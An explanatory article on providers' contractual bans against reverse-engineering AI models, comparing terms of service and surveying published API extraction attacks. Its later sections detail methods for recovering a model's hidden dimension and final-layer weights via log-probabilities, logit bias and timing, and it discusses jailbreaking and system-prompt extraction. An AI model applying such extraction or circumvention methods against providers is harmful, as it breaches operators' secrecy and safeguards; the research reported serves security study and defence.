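# Bans on Reverse-Engineering AI Models: Terms of Service, Extraction Attacks and the Value of Secrecy

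## What a provider keeps secret and what a user can reach

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people who use one never have a copy of it. They type into a website or an app, or they write software that sends text to a company's computers and gets an answer back. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is its provider. OpenAI and Anthropic, which offer their strongest models this way, keep secret the numbers that make up each model, much of the text that governs its behaviour and the data they trained it on. They also require customers to accept terms of service, a contract that forbids reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made.

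People who argue about these bans often conflate three questions: whether an ordinary customer can recover the secret, whether the contract or the law behind it stops or punishes the attempt, and whether the secrecy makes anyone safer. Answering one settles little about the others. A provider might lose a secret easily and win in court against whoever took it, yet have protected only its own sales. A secret might also matter a great deal to public safety even though the contract does nothing to deter the people most likely to steal it.

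### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant on a provider's model, and a customer asks it what a transfer abroad costs. The bank is the operator, the business that uses the model in its own product. Its software sends the question to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send text to the model and receive its answers. The software also puts a system prompt before the question. The customer normally never sees this prompt, which contains instructions the bank wrote in advance about tone, which products to mention and what to decline.

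The model receives all of this as one continuous sequence. OpenAI has published the exact format for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download). Software adds markers to show where each message begins and ends and the role of its author, then joins the messages together. A short system message comes first, with the model's identity, the current date and the level of reasoning effort. Next comes the "developer message", OpenAI's term for what most people call the system prompt, and then the user's question. A final marker opens the assistant's turn. According to *Chat Templates*, an Asimov Addendum essay on these formats, the model therefore receives a lot of information that the developer never typed.

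When instructions conflict, the gpt-oss models give system text priority over developer text, and developer text priority over user text. The models learned this ranking in training. They process a bank's confidential instructions and a customer's question with the same arithmetic, with no partition between the two.

Before the arithmetic starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The markers are also tokens. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect AI models from theft, puts the average at about four tokens for every three words.

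The weights do the rest. They are the numbers that the developer's computers adjusted, over and over, while the model learned from its training data, and they stay fixed while it answers. The tokens pass through layer after layer of calculation with these numbers, and the result is a list of values, a vector, whose length engineers call the hidden dimension. A last step turns that vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The score is a logit, and a high logit marks a likely next token. To convert the logits z into probabilities p, the software computes

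p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the "temperature", a setting that makes the output more or less random. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to 0.87. The software draws one token according to these odds, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the whole calculation for the next token, until the model produces a token that means "stop".

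A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. In the toy case at T = 1, the three values are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits, so anyone who receives log-probabilities learns the logits up to an additive constant, while someone who receives only text learns only which token was sampled.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The gpt-oss models put this reasoning in an "analysis" channel and the reply in a "final" channel. OpenAI did not train the analysis to the same safety standards as the reply, so it advises developers not to show it to end users. If the bank followed that advice, its customer would see only the reply.

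What an API returns depends on the model and the request. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's interfaces, a reply contains text and token counts. On request, it also includes the log-probability of each output token and up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position. A caller can also set the temperature and add a chosen amount to the logit of any token before sampling. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, lists log-probabilities and the logit adjustment as unsupported for reasoning models of the o3 and o4-mini generation. These options are meant for developers' convenience, but they also determine how precisely an outsider can measure the model.

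Researchers call a customer's position black-box access. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the ability to submit prompts and receive outputs without access to the model's internals. Someone with white-box access has the weights, so they can read every intermediate value in the calculation and alter the model. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss has white-box access to it. The bank, which pays for a model on the provider's servers, has only black-box access, and the bank's customer sees even less.

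### The secrets, and what a leak costs

A user's request passes through most of what a provider or operator wants to hide. These secrets differ a good deal in where they are located and in how much a leak would harm the owner.

| Secret | Where it sits | Who holds it | Replacing it once known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very large files on the provider's servers | The provider; few staff need to read the whole file | Only by training again |
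| Architecture and training methods | Code, documents, people's memories | Many of the provider's engineers and researchers | Only by a new design, for a new model |
| System prompt | Text at the head of each request | The operator that wrote it, or the provider for its own apps | In minutes, by editing the text |
| Hidden reasoning | Text the model generates afresh for each request | The provider; customers may get a summary or an encrypted copy | Nothing to replace; each trace belongs to one request |
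| Training data | The provider's storage, and often the public web | The provider, along with publishers and data sellers | Only for the next model; the current one has already learned from it |
| Safety filters | Checks on input and output around the model; refusals inside the weights | The provider, and operators that add their own | Outer checks quickly; refusals by further training |

Weights differ from a provider's other secrets because they combine everything that went into making them. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens for a model of that period. He also needs the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the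 weights fit into, which he may be able to infer from the file. The provider can retrain its own model, but the stolen copy will work as before, outside any filter or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

The same study treats architecture as harder to guard than weights, because it contains far less information, little enough for an engineer to remember, and many more employees need it for their work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, extends the point to design know-how in general. Participants in its workshop thought that some of the most valuable ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call. Outsiders may also infer parts of an architecture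 from a model's benchmark results, outputs and response times, though a subtle training trick may not be detectable from outside. Stolen know-how is less valuable at first than stolen weights, since the thief needs chips, data and skilled staff to use it, but it can become more valuable later because he can apply it to every model he builds afterwards.

A system prompt is the easiest of these secrets to replace, since an operator can rewrite it in minutes, but this does little for an operator that needs its prompt to stay confidential for months. The new prompt goes into the same place in the same model's input, so whoever extracted the old one can try the same method again.

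Providers guard hidden reasoning more closely than the rest of the output. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that their software must send back unchanged if the conversation continues. On several of Anthropic's recent models, requests that try to get the reasoning into the ordinary reply may be refused, and the API has a separate category for these refusals. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with summaries, encrypted copies and a count of the hidden tokens the customer pays for. In OpenAI's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning.

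Anthropic says it returns summaries to prevent misuse. It also has a commercial interest in doing so, since a record of how a strong model works through problems is useful for training a weaker one. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports Xint's claim that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make such copying cheaper.

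The secret in training data is often the selection of documents more than the documents themselves. Developers scrape much of the data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND points out, so they never had exclusive control of it. An outsider cannot look up which sources a developer used, how it cleaned and weighted them, or whether the data includes private or copyrighted material.

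Safety measures come in two layers. The first consists of checks outside the model, such as the moderation of requests and outputs that a caller can switch on in OpenAI's API. The owner can change these checks without changing the model's weights. The second is the model's tendency to refuse certain requests, which comes from training and is stored in the weights. This tendency is slower to change, and anyone who obtains leaked weights gets it too.

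### Who might want them

In the mildest case, a curious user asks a chatbot what instructions it was given. The user usually wants only the system prompt and has only the chat window to get it with.

A researcher may use the same access far more systematically, sending thousands of queries to test, for example, whether a model repeats private data from its training set or whether its filters can be bypassed. Researchers generally intend to publish under their real names, which makes any breach of contract easy to see.

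Competitors want the model's abilities, and they can try to copy those without access to the weights. In the scheme Zhao and colleagues describe, the copier sends many prompts, stores each one with the model's answer, and trains a second model to match those answers as closely as possible. Zhao and colleagues judge that recovering all the weights of a model with billions of them is still impractical this way. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and by July 2026 it had become a diplomatic matter. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios framed Chinese companies' distillation of Claude and ChatGPT as "stealing". It also says that nobody outside the company knows how much of the Chinese model Kimi K3's advanced abilities came from distillation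 and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

An intruder may also try to steal the model's files. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and staging an armed break-in. It sorts attackers into five levels of capability, with the best-funded state operations at the top. Only two of the methods, model extraction and model distillation, work by querying a model and learning from its answers. The others exploit software, hardware, buildings or people.

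Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. Ordinary users and researchers have normally done so, as has a competitor that opens an account, even if the provider doesn't know who is behind it. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a data centre hasn't accepted the terms, and neither has a stranger who downloads a leaked model file. An employee who steals such a file is subject to an employment contract and the general law. A ban on reverse engineering therefore applies to people who study a model through the access its provider offers, and a provider that fears the theft of its weights has to rely mainly on security measures, staff vetting and criminal law.

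## What the terms of service forbid

The contract a user accepts depends on how they access the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, cover individuals who use ChatGPT outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have a separate version. The bank in the earlier example would accept OpenAI's business terms because its software uses the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to people who chat with its Claude models, while API customers have a separate contract. Microsoft offers organisations its Product Terms, while consumers are covered by the Microsoft Services Agreement, which also governs their email and Xbox accounts. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* apply to developers who build on its Gemini models.

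Providers often revise these terms. Microsoft extended its bans on scraping and reverse engineering to all its online services for organisations on 15 June 2026, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), and Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists another amendment dated 15 November. xAI's *Terms of Service* for the Grok chatbot, quoted below, are an older edition. The company is now called SpaceXSI, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) are dated 27 October 2026.

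| Terms | Edition | What users may not take apart or discover | What users may not build | Exception where the law overrides the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | Source code and underlying components, including models | Models that compete with OpenAI, from its output | Yes |
| Anthropic, consumer | 8 October 2025 | The services, by reducing them to human-readable form | Competing products and services, including AI models | Yes |
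| Google, Gemini API | 2025 | Any component, including underlying data and weights | Competing models | None in the clause |
| Microsoft, consumer | 30 September 2025 | Underlying components, including weights | Any AI technology | None in the AI clause |
| Microsoft, business | After June 2026 | Underlying components, including weights | AI with substantially similar functions, from synthetic data | None in the AI clause |
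| xAI, consumer | Before 27 October 2026 | The service, by reverse engineering or decompiling | Competing models or services | None in the clause |

### Taking the model apart

The reverse-engineering clause comes from ordinary software licences. Customers receive a program for a personal computer as machine code, and decompiling turns that code back into something a programmer can read. OpenAI (2023) used the same vocabulary in its terms of 14 March, which forbade users to "reverse assemble, reverse compile, decompile, translate" or otherwise try to discover source code or "underlying components". Someone who chats with a model on a distant server has no file to decompile, so "underlying components" is the most important phrase. OpenAI still uses it, and now specifies that it includes "our models, algorithms, or systems". One edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* also listed "model extraction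 or stealing attacks".

Microsoft's and Google's terms expressly mention weights. Microsoft's business customers may not "exfiltrate the weights of any AI models", and its consumers may not try to "determine and remove" them. Weights were the only example in the consumer clause when Microsoft first added AI rules to that agreement, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft changes Services Agreement to add restrictions for AI offerings*. The consumer agreement of 30 September 2025 also bans extracting parts of the AI services "from your device", a later addition which implies that some of the software runs on the customer's machine. Strategic Revenue reports that the next edition, of 30 September 2026, still forbids users to extract weights.

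Mentions of training data are harder to find in these contracts. In May 2024 Google barred Gemini developers from extracting or replicating "the underlying models (e.g., parameter weights)". By 2025 it had widened the ban to any component, "including the underlying data or models". Of all these clauses, this one comes closest to covering training data, although "underlying data" could also mean other data the service relies on. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a later summary from a site that tracks such contracts, still lists the ban on reverse engineering or replicating components.

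### Collecting output and training on it

Measuring a model from outside usually takes many queries, so bans on automation can restrict it. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users from extracting data or output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic forbids scraping and any access by bot or script, but exempts customers who use an API key. OpenAI's 2023 terms had a similar exemption. A researcher who runs ten thousand queries from a script may therefore breach the contract with a consumer account but comply with this rule with an API account, even though the model and the questions are the same. A provider can see automation in its logs, but has to infer the purpose of the queries.

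The bans on building other models restrict what customers do with the answers they receive. OpenAI assigns ownership of the output to the user but forbids using it to develop competing models, so a person can own a text and still breach the terms by training a competing model on it. xAI listed "distilling" among the things consumers may not do to its service. An older edition of xAI's enterprise *Terms of Service* had no such phrase, but another edition forbids customers to "distill model behavior".

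These clauses vary widely in breadth. Microsoft's consumer terms forbid using its AI services, or data from them, to create, train or improve "any AI technology", directly or indirectly. Read literally, that would stop a hobbyist from using Copilot's answers to train a spam filter. Microsoft's terms for business customers are narrower. They forbid generating output for the express purpose of making synthetic training data for AI with "substantially similar functionality" to a Microsoft service, with exceptions for some models. Google began with a broad ban in its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), which did not let users develop "machine learning models or related technology" with the services. Its Gemini API terms bar only models that compete with those services, but ConductAtlas found in July 2026 that Google's general terms forbid people to train third-party models on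 its AI-generated content.

### Getting past safeguards

OpenAI forbids users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic has a similar rule. Microsoft's consumer agreement is more specific and gives "jailbreaking" as an example of forbidden conduct. Jailbreaking means trying to make a model do what its provider has trained or instructed it to refuse. Microsoft's terms for the Copilot chatbot add "prompt-based manipulation" without defining it (Microsoft, 2025).

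Only Microsoft mentions system prompts, which it calls "Metaprompts". Its business customers may not intentionally evade or disrupt "restrictions in Metaprompts". Microsoft treats this as one way of trying to gain unauthorised access to a service, a phrase familiar from computer-crime law. The rule protects the restrictions in the prompt more clearly than the secrecy of its text. A user who tricks the model into revealing a system prompt has evaded a restriction if the prompt tells the model not to reveal it, but if there is no such instruction and the model simply answers, it is hard to say what the user evaded.

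The social network X, which carries Grok, has gone further. Its 2026 terms define misuse to include bypassing platform controls through jailbreaking, prompt engineering or injection, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Prompt injection usually means planting instructions in text that a model will read. Prompt engineering means wording requests well, and it breaks this rule only when a user does it to get around a control.

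### Whether asking a question counts

Asking a chatbot what its hidden instructions are could loosely be called a very mild kind of reverse engineering, but whether it breaches the terms of service depends on their wording.

Anthropic's consumer clause seems the least likely to cover asking for a system prompt. It lists decompiling, reverse engineering and disassembling, and ends with "otherwise reduce our Services to human-readable form". The ending suggests that everything in the list is a way to make unreadable code readable. A system prompt is already plain text, so asking for it does not reduce anything to human-readable form. xAI's enterprise clause is about obtaining source code, and neither a system prompt nor a table of weights is source code in the usual sense.

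OpenAI's wording is broader. It covers any attempt to "discover" an underlying component, by any method, so typing a question could count even if the answer reveals nothing. ChatGPT's system prompt is arguably a component of ChatGPT. But that reading would also cover a user who asks which model is answering, and a judge might hesitate to call that a breach. Lawyers often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it. Here those are "reverse engineer" and "decompile", which imply technical effort, so "discover" might require it too. Microsoft's AI clauses leave less room for that argument because they forbid customers to use the AI service itself to discover its components, and people normally use a chatbot by sending it text.

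Some of the harder cases may depend on the user's purpose. A developer who requests log-probabilities from OpenAI's API is using a documented feature, but someone who makes the same requests to calculate the model's hidden dimension is trying to discover how the model is built.

OpenAI's clause protects "our Services", which might not include the bank's system prompt, because the bank wrote it. Under the edition of the business terms that lists extraction attacks, the bank must not permit its end users to attempt them, but that is a promise to OpenAI. To have a contractual claim against a person who extracts its prompt, the bank would probably have to forbid extraction in its own terms.

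A user whose questions do not count as reverse engineering may still breach another clause. Anthropic also forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". That rule could cover someone who publishes an embarrassing system prompt.

### The exception for what the law allows

OpenAI and Anthropic both lift the reverse-engineering ban for consumers where the law prohibits such a ban, because some countries give software users rights that a contract can't take away. Under the EU's Software Directive of 2009, a lawful user may observe and test a program to understand the ideas behind it, and may decompile it where this is indispensable for making other software work with it. Contract terms that remove these rights are void. OpenAI uses the same exception in its EU terms, and ConductAtlas connects the ban there with EU software law.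 The exception lets a company use much the same text in many countries without claiming a power that some of them deny it.

In both companies' consumer terms, the exception applies only to the item on reverse engineering. The items on automated collection, competing models and safeguards have no such exception, so a user with a legal right to study the software might still breach the contract by doing it with a script. Users also need to know their local law to work out what the contract forbids.

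Microsoft includes a similar exception in some of its general contracts, such as the *Terms and Conditions* for a developer programme and the Microsoft Customer Agreement. Its AI clauses have no such exception, and neither does the sentence in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* that forbids business customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". The omission may matter less than it seems, because a right that no contract can remove survives even if the contract doesn't mention it. Microsoft's consumer agreement also includes a general statement that its terms apply only as far as the law permits. A later section on enforceability covers how far these rights extend to a model that the customer never downloads.

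### What a provider can do about a breach

A provider controls the account, so it can punish a suspected breach without going to court. OpenAI may suspend or delete an account if it determines the user broke the terms or the use could cause risk or harm. Anthropic may act without notice if it believes the user broke its terms, and the user gets no refund. Both companies accept appeals.

Neither company's consumer terms require a warning first, but OpenAI has sent warnings. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, a model that showed users only a summary of its reasoning. Some users tried to get the full text. Ars Technica reported that month that OpenAI had emailed a number of them, alleging that they had tried to circumvent safeguards and threatening to cut off their access to the model. OpenAI thus treated questions about hidden reasoning as attempts to get around a safety measure, so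 it didn't have to argue that asking a question can be reverse engineering.

Microsoft may close a consumer's account at once for violating its terms, and the owner may lose access to email and files, along with content licences and account balances. For Copilot, the company reserves the right to revoke access at its sole discretion, possibly to all its other services too, though users can ask it to reconsider. Business customers have better protection, because Microsoft promises to suspend a service only as far as reasonably necessary and normally to give notice. It also promises to defend them if a third party brings a copyright claim over a model's output, but not if they evaded the content filters or the restrictions in the metaprompt while producing it.

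Recovering money is harder for a provider, which would ordinarily have to show what it lost because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's consumer terms set a fixed sum for a breach. Anthropic's consumers agree to cover its losses from any breach or "alleged breach", while OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, and only against third-party claims. Both companies cap their own liability to a user at $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater, but do not cap the user's liability to them.

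Anthropic has prepared more carefully for an injunction, a court order to stop. Its users agree that breaching the usage rules would cause irreparable harm and that damages would be difficult to determine. They also agree not to demand that Anthropic prove actual damage or post a bond, the security a court may require in case the order turns out to be wrong. An injunction could stop further queries but couldn't restore the secrecy of anything already published.

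The terms also differ on where disputes are heard. Anthropic sends them to the courts of San Francisco. OpenAI requires arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. OpenAI can still go straight to court for an injunction against unauthorised use or abuse, which would let it try to stop someone from probing its models. Microsoft also requires arbitration for US consumers, and has moved new cases from the American Arbitration Association to another provider, JAMS (Microsoft, 2026). xAI's terms favour the company more openly. According to Zhu's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms*, xAI may sue users in the country where they live, but users must sue xAI in Texas.

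## Recovering weights and architecture from an API

A ban on discovering a model's weights only matters if a customer could discover them. In March 2024, two research teams independently published nearly the same method for calculating part of a commercial model from the answers its API returned. The method needs little more than linear algebra, and on small models it cost a few dollars. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs, but outsiders have found other ways to estimate a model's dimensions and size.

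### Why the scores reveal the last layer

The last step of a model's calculation, which turns a vector into one logit per token, is a matrix multiplication:

z = Wh

Here h is the vector, which has d entries (d is the hidden dimension). W is a weight matrix with d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z is the list of logits. The layers that produce h are complicated, but each logit is a weighted sum of the d numbers in h. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. For example, LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8192, so the 8192 numbers in h determine all 32,000 logits.

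Consider a toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might produce these logits:

| Prompt | h (hidden from the user) | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the last four columns. The third row equals the first minus the second, and any other prompt would produce some combination of the first two rows, because h has only two entries that can vary. Token C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's, so every list of four logits lies on the same plane. The outsider can work out both rules without seeing W, and can then predict the logits of C and D from those of A and B.

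For a real model, the researcher collects logits from more than d prompts, stacks them in a matrix and counts how many rows are linearly independent. Because of rounding errors, rows are almost never exact combinations of other rows, so the researcher estimates the count from the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The toy matrix has singular values of about 8.95, 3.99 and 0, though rounding would make the last one tiny instead of zero. The hidden dimension is the number of singular values before the sharp drop.

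In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested their method for estimating a model's hidden dimension on six open-weight models, where they could check the results. Five estimates were within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

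The same calculation recovers W, with one limitation. In the toy case, the outsider can write the first two rows of logits as the columns of a new matrix, (3, 1, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 3, 0). That matrix equals W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix made of the first two hidden vectors. No further logits would separate the two factors, because for any invertible matrix G

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

so a model with the last layer WG and suitably altered hidden vectors would give identical answers. The outsider learns W only up to a linear transformation. For LLaMA 65B, that would leave 8192 × 8192, or about 67 million, numbers undetermined out of the 262 million in the matrix. Carlini and colleagues showed that a finer analysis could roughly halve the number of unknowns, but they had no efficient algorithm for it. Finer constraints on the outputs do exist. A model's outputs lie on an ellipse within the flat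 space, and according to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), the number of queries that the best known method needs to find this ellipse grows with the cube of the hidden dimension. Doubling the dimension would multiply the number of queries by eight.

### What it cost in 2024

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and also accepted a logit bias, an amount between −100 and 100 that a customer could add to the logits of chosen tokens. Together these options were enough. A large bias pushes an unlikely token into the top five, where the API reports its log-probability. If y is a reported log-probability, B the bias and R a reference token that has received none, then

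z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

The unknown constant that separates log-probabilities from logits appears in both y(i) and y(R), so it cancels. The reference token takes up one slot, so each query measures four other tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. Finding the dimension alone takes fewer queries, because measuring slightly more than d tokens for each prompt is enough.

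OpenAI gave the team permission to try this on five models that it was selling on 1 January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

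OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. The team extracted the full matrix for ada and babbage for under $20, but not for the other three models, to protect their weights. It published the dimensions of the three older models, which OpenAI had since retired, and withheld the two for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request.

The other team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), published an estimate of the width of a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from it for under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Developers usually choose powers of two, and errors in the data can only make the width appear larger, so the team concluded that the true figure was probably 4096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they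 suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used a similar number for each token, though it could have many more in total if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its weights at a time.

These attacks recovered a very small part of each model. In LLaMA 65B, the whole matrix has 8192 × 32,000 weights, or about 0.26 billion of the model's 65 billion (0.4%). Nobody can run a model with only its last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. They thought the result mattered because nobody had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The hidden dimension may be more useful to a competitor than the matrix, since it gives some indication of the whole model's size.

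Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that customers could detect unannounced updates by twice measuring the space in which a model's outputs lie, since this space changes whenever the provider alters the model's last layer. If the outputs changed but the space stayed the same, the provider had probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. The researchers hoped that providers would leave the options in place for this reason.

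### Closing the interface

Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs. Choosing a defence was difficult because developers had good uses for the API options that leaked information. For example, developers use logit bias to block unwanted words or force an answer into a fixed format.

Removing logit bias is the most reliable change to the API. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. A provider could let users ban specific tokens instead, which would keep some of the feature's usefulness. A milder option is to forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which Carlini and colleagues estimated would make the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack would still work, because an attacker can increase a token's bias until the model produces that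 token, and the amount needed reveals how far its logit was below the top token's. Their best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API also returned log-probabilities.

Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this extra expense, but doubted the expense would last. Once someone publishes a map of a model's output space, others need to measure only about d tokens to work out all the logits for a new prompt. In their example, this reduces the number of calls from 25,000 to about 800.

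A provider can also change the model to hide its width. Carlini and colleagues attached extra columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise, which made the model appear 1024 wide instead of 768 with little effect on its predictions. A provider could also try to detect suspicious patterns of queries, but Carlini and colleagues noted that attackers have often evaded such detectors.

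Descriptions of what APIs now return don't quite agree. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) says OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, for a handful of models and through workarounds. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) says APIs typically return log-probabilities for the top 5 or top 20 tokens, which matches OpenAI's own reference page. On Microsoft's service, however, some of OpenAI's reasoning models offer neither log-probabilities nor logit bias, so how well a customer can measure a model depends heavily on which model it is.

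If an API gives probabilities for only the top 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000, the customer knows only the combined probability of the other 99,980 and that none of them is more likely than the twentieth. Many different distributions fit those facts. Without a bias to move hidden tokens into the top 20, the customer has to wait for the model to produce them by chance.

### Measuring a model through one number and a clock

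*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes NightVision, an attack on APIs that return the log-probability of each token the model produces but nothing about the alternatives. The attack also measures how long the model takes to reply.

Under this restriction, an attacker has to sample the same prompt repeatedly to see more of the distribution. This fails for most prompts, because the model keeps choosing from a few likely tokens. NightVision therefore searches for strings of unrelated characters after which the model spreads probability over many tokens, and sets a high temperature to spread it further. It samples each of 20,000 such prompts up to a million times, then discards prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared at least once under every remaining prompt. This leaves a complete table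 of log-probabilities, which the attacker can analyse much as Carlini and colleagues did. The singular values of this smaller, noisier table decline gradually instead of dropping sharply, so the attacker has to estimate the hidden dimension from the shape of the curve.

Timing supplies the depth, meaning the number of layers. When a prompt is very long and the reply very short, nearly all the delay comes from reading the prompt. Ellis and colleagues model that delay as

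T ≈ α + β · L · ℓ² · d

where L is the number of layers and ℓ the length of the prompt. They fit α and β on open-weight models of known shape, time the target at several prompt lengths, and solve for L. To estimate the total number of weights, they assume that the target resembles Meta's Llama 3, which gives roughly

P ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

for a vocabulary of V tokens. With V at 128,000, d at 4096 and 32 layers, the formula gives 8.0 billion, about right for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

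Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights, which they ran themselves. The estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for 4 models and within 10% for 12. For models of at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and size were off by about 53% on average, assuming the attacker already knew the true hidden dimension. When the researchers used their own estimates throughout, the average errors on these larger models were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for size. A commercial service might be harder to time, because the attacker doesn't know its hardware or how it shares that hardware among customers. Even among the test models, the Qwen 3.5 family from China's Alibaba needed a different timing formula from the rest.

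Models with billions of weights needed more than 200 billion tokens, and the largest runs used about 800 billion. Prices differ between models and between input and output, but at an assumed $1 per million tokens, 200 billion tokens would cost $200,000. That is a thousand times the $200 that Carlini and colleagues spent in 2024 to find the exact dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. To match their cost, the price would have to fall to a tenth of a cent per million tokens. Ellis and colleagues put the increase over the older attack at 12 to 190 times. Their figure is smaller because they compare their attack with a slower version of the older one, in which each query reveals a single logit.

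The attack would also be slow. Collecting a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts requires 20 billion requests, which would take about 230 days at a thousand requests per second. The provider could notice them during that time.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

An attacker may be able to estimate a model's size without log-probabilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this using ordinary answers to factual questions. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened the way it can solve a logic puzzle, so if it knows the year, it must have stored it in its weights. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so the number of obscure facts it knows gives a rough idea of how many weights it has.

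Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, dropped the ambiguous ones, and tested 93 open-weight models of known size on the remaining 1,311. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. Some were far off, including an estimate of about 490 billion weights for an Nvidia model that has 70 billion.

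The method gives wide ranges for commercial models. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which implies about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is about 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Only two of the open-weight models Li used for calibration had more than a trillion weights, so estimates this large are less certain than the ranges suggest.

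Refusals also distort the estimates. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 1.3 trillion weights, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. The later models more often decline to answer when unsure, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so Li doesn't think the models shrank. He treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

The method is much cheaper than NightVision and seems about as accurate on size, though the two teams used different models and measured error differently. It is also harder to block. A provider can stop returning log-probabilities and lose only a few developers, but a chatbot that stopped answering factual questions would be of little use. Training a model to admit ignorance more often hides some of its knowledge, as the Opus figures show, and a provider might do that for unrelated reasons.

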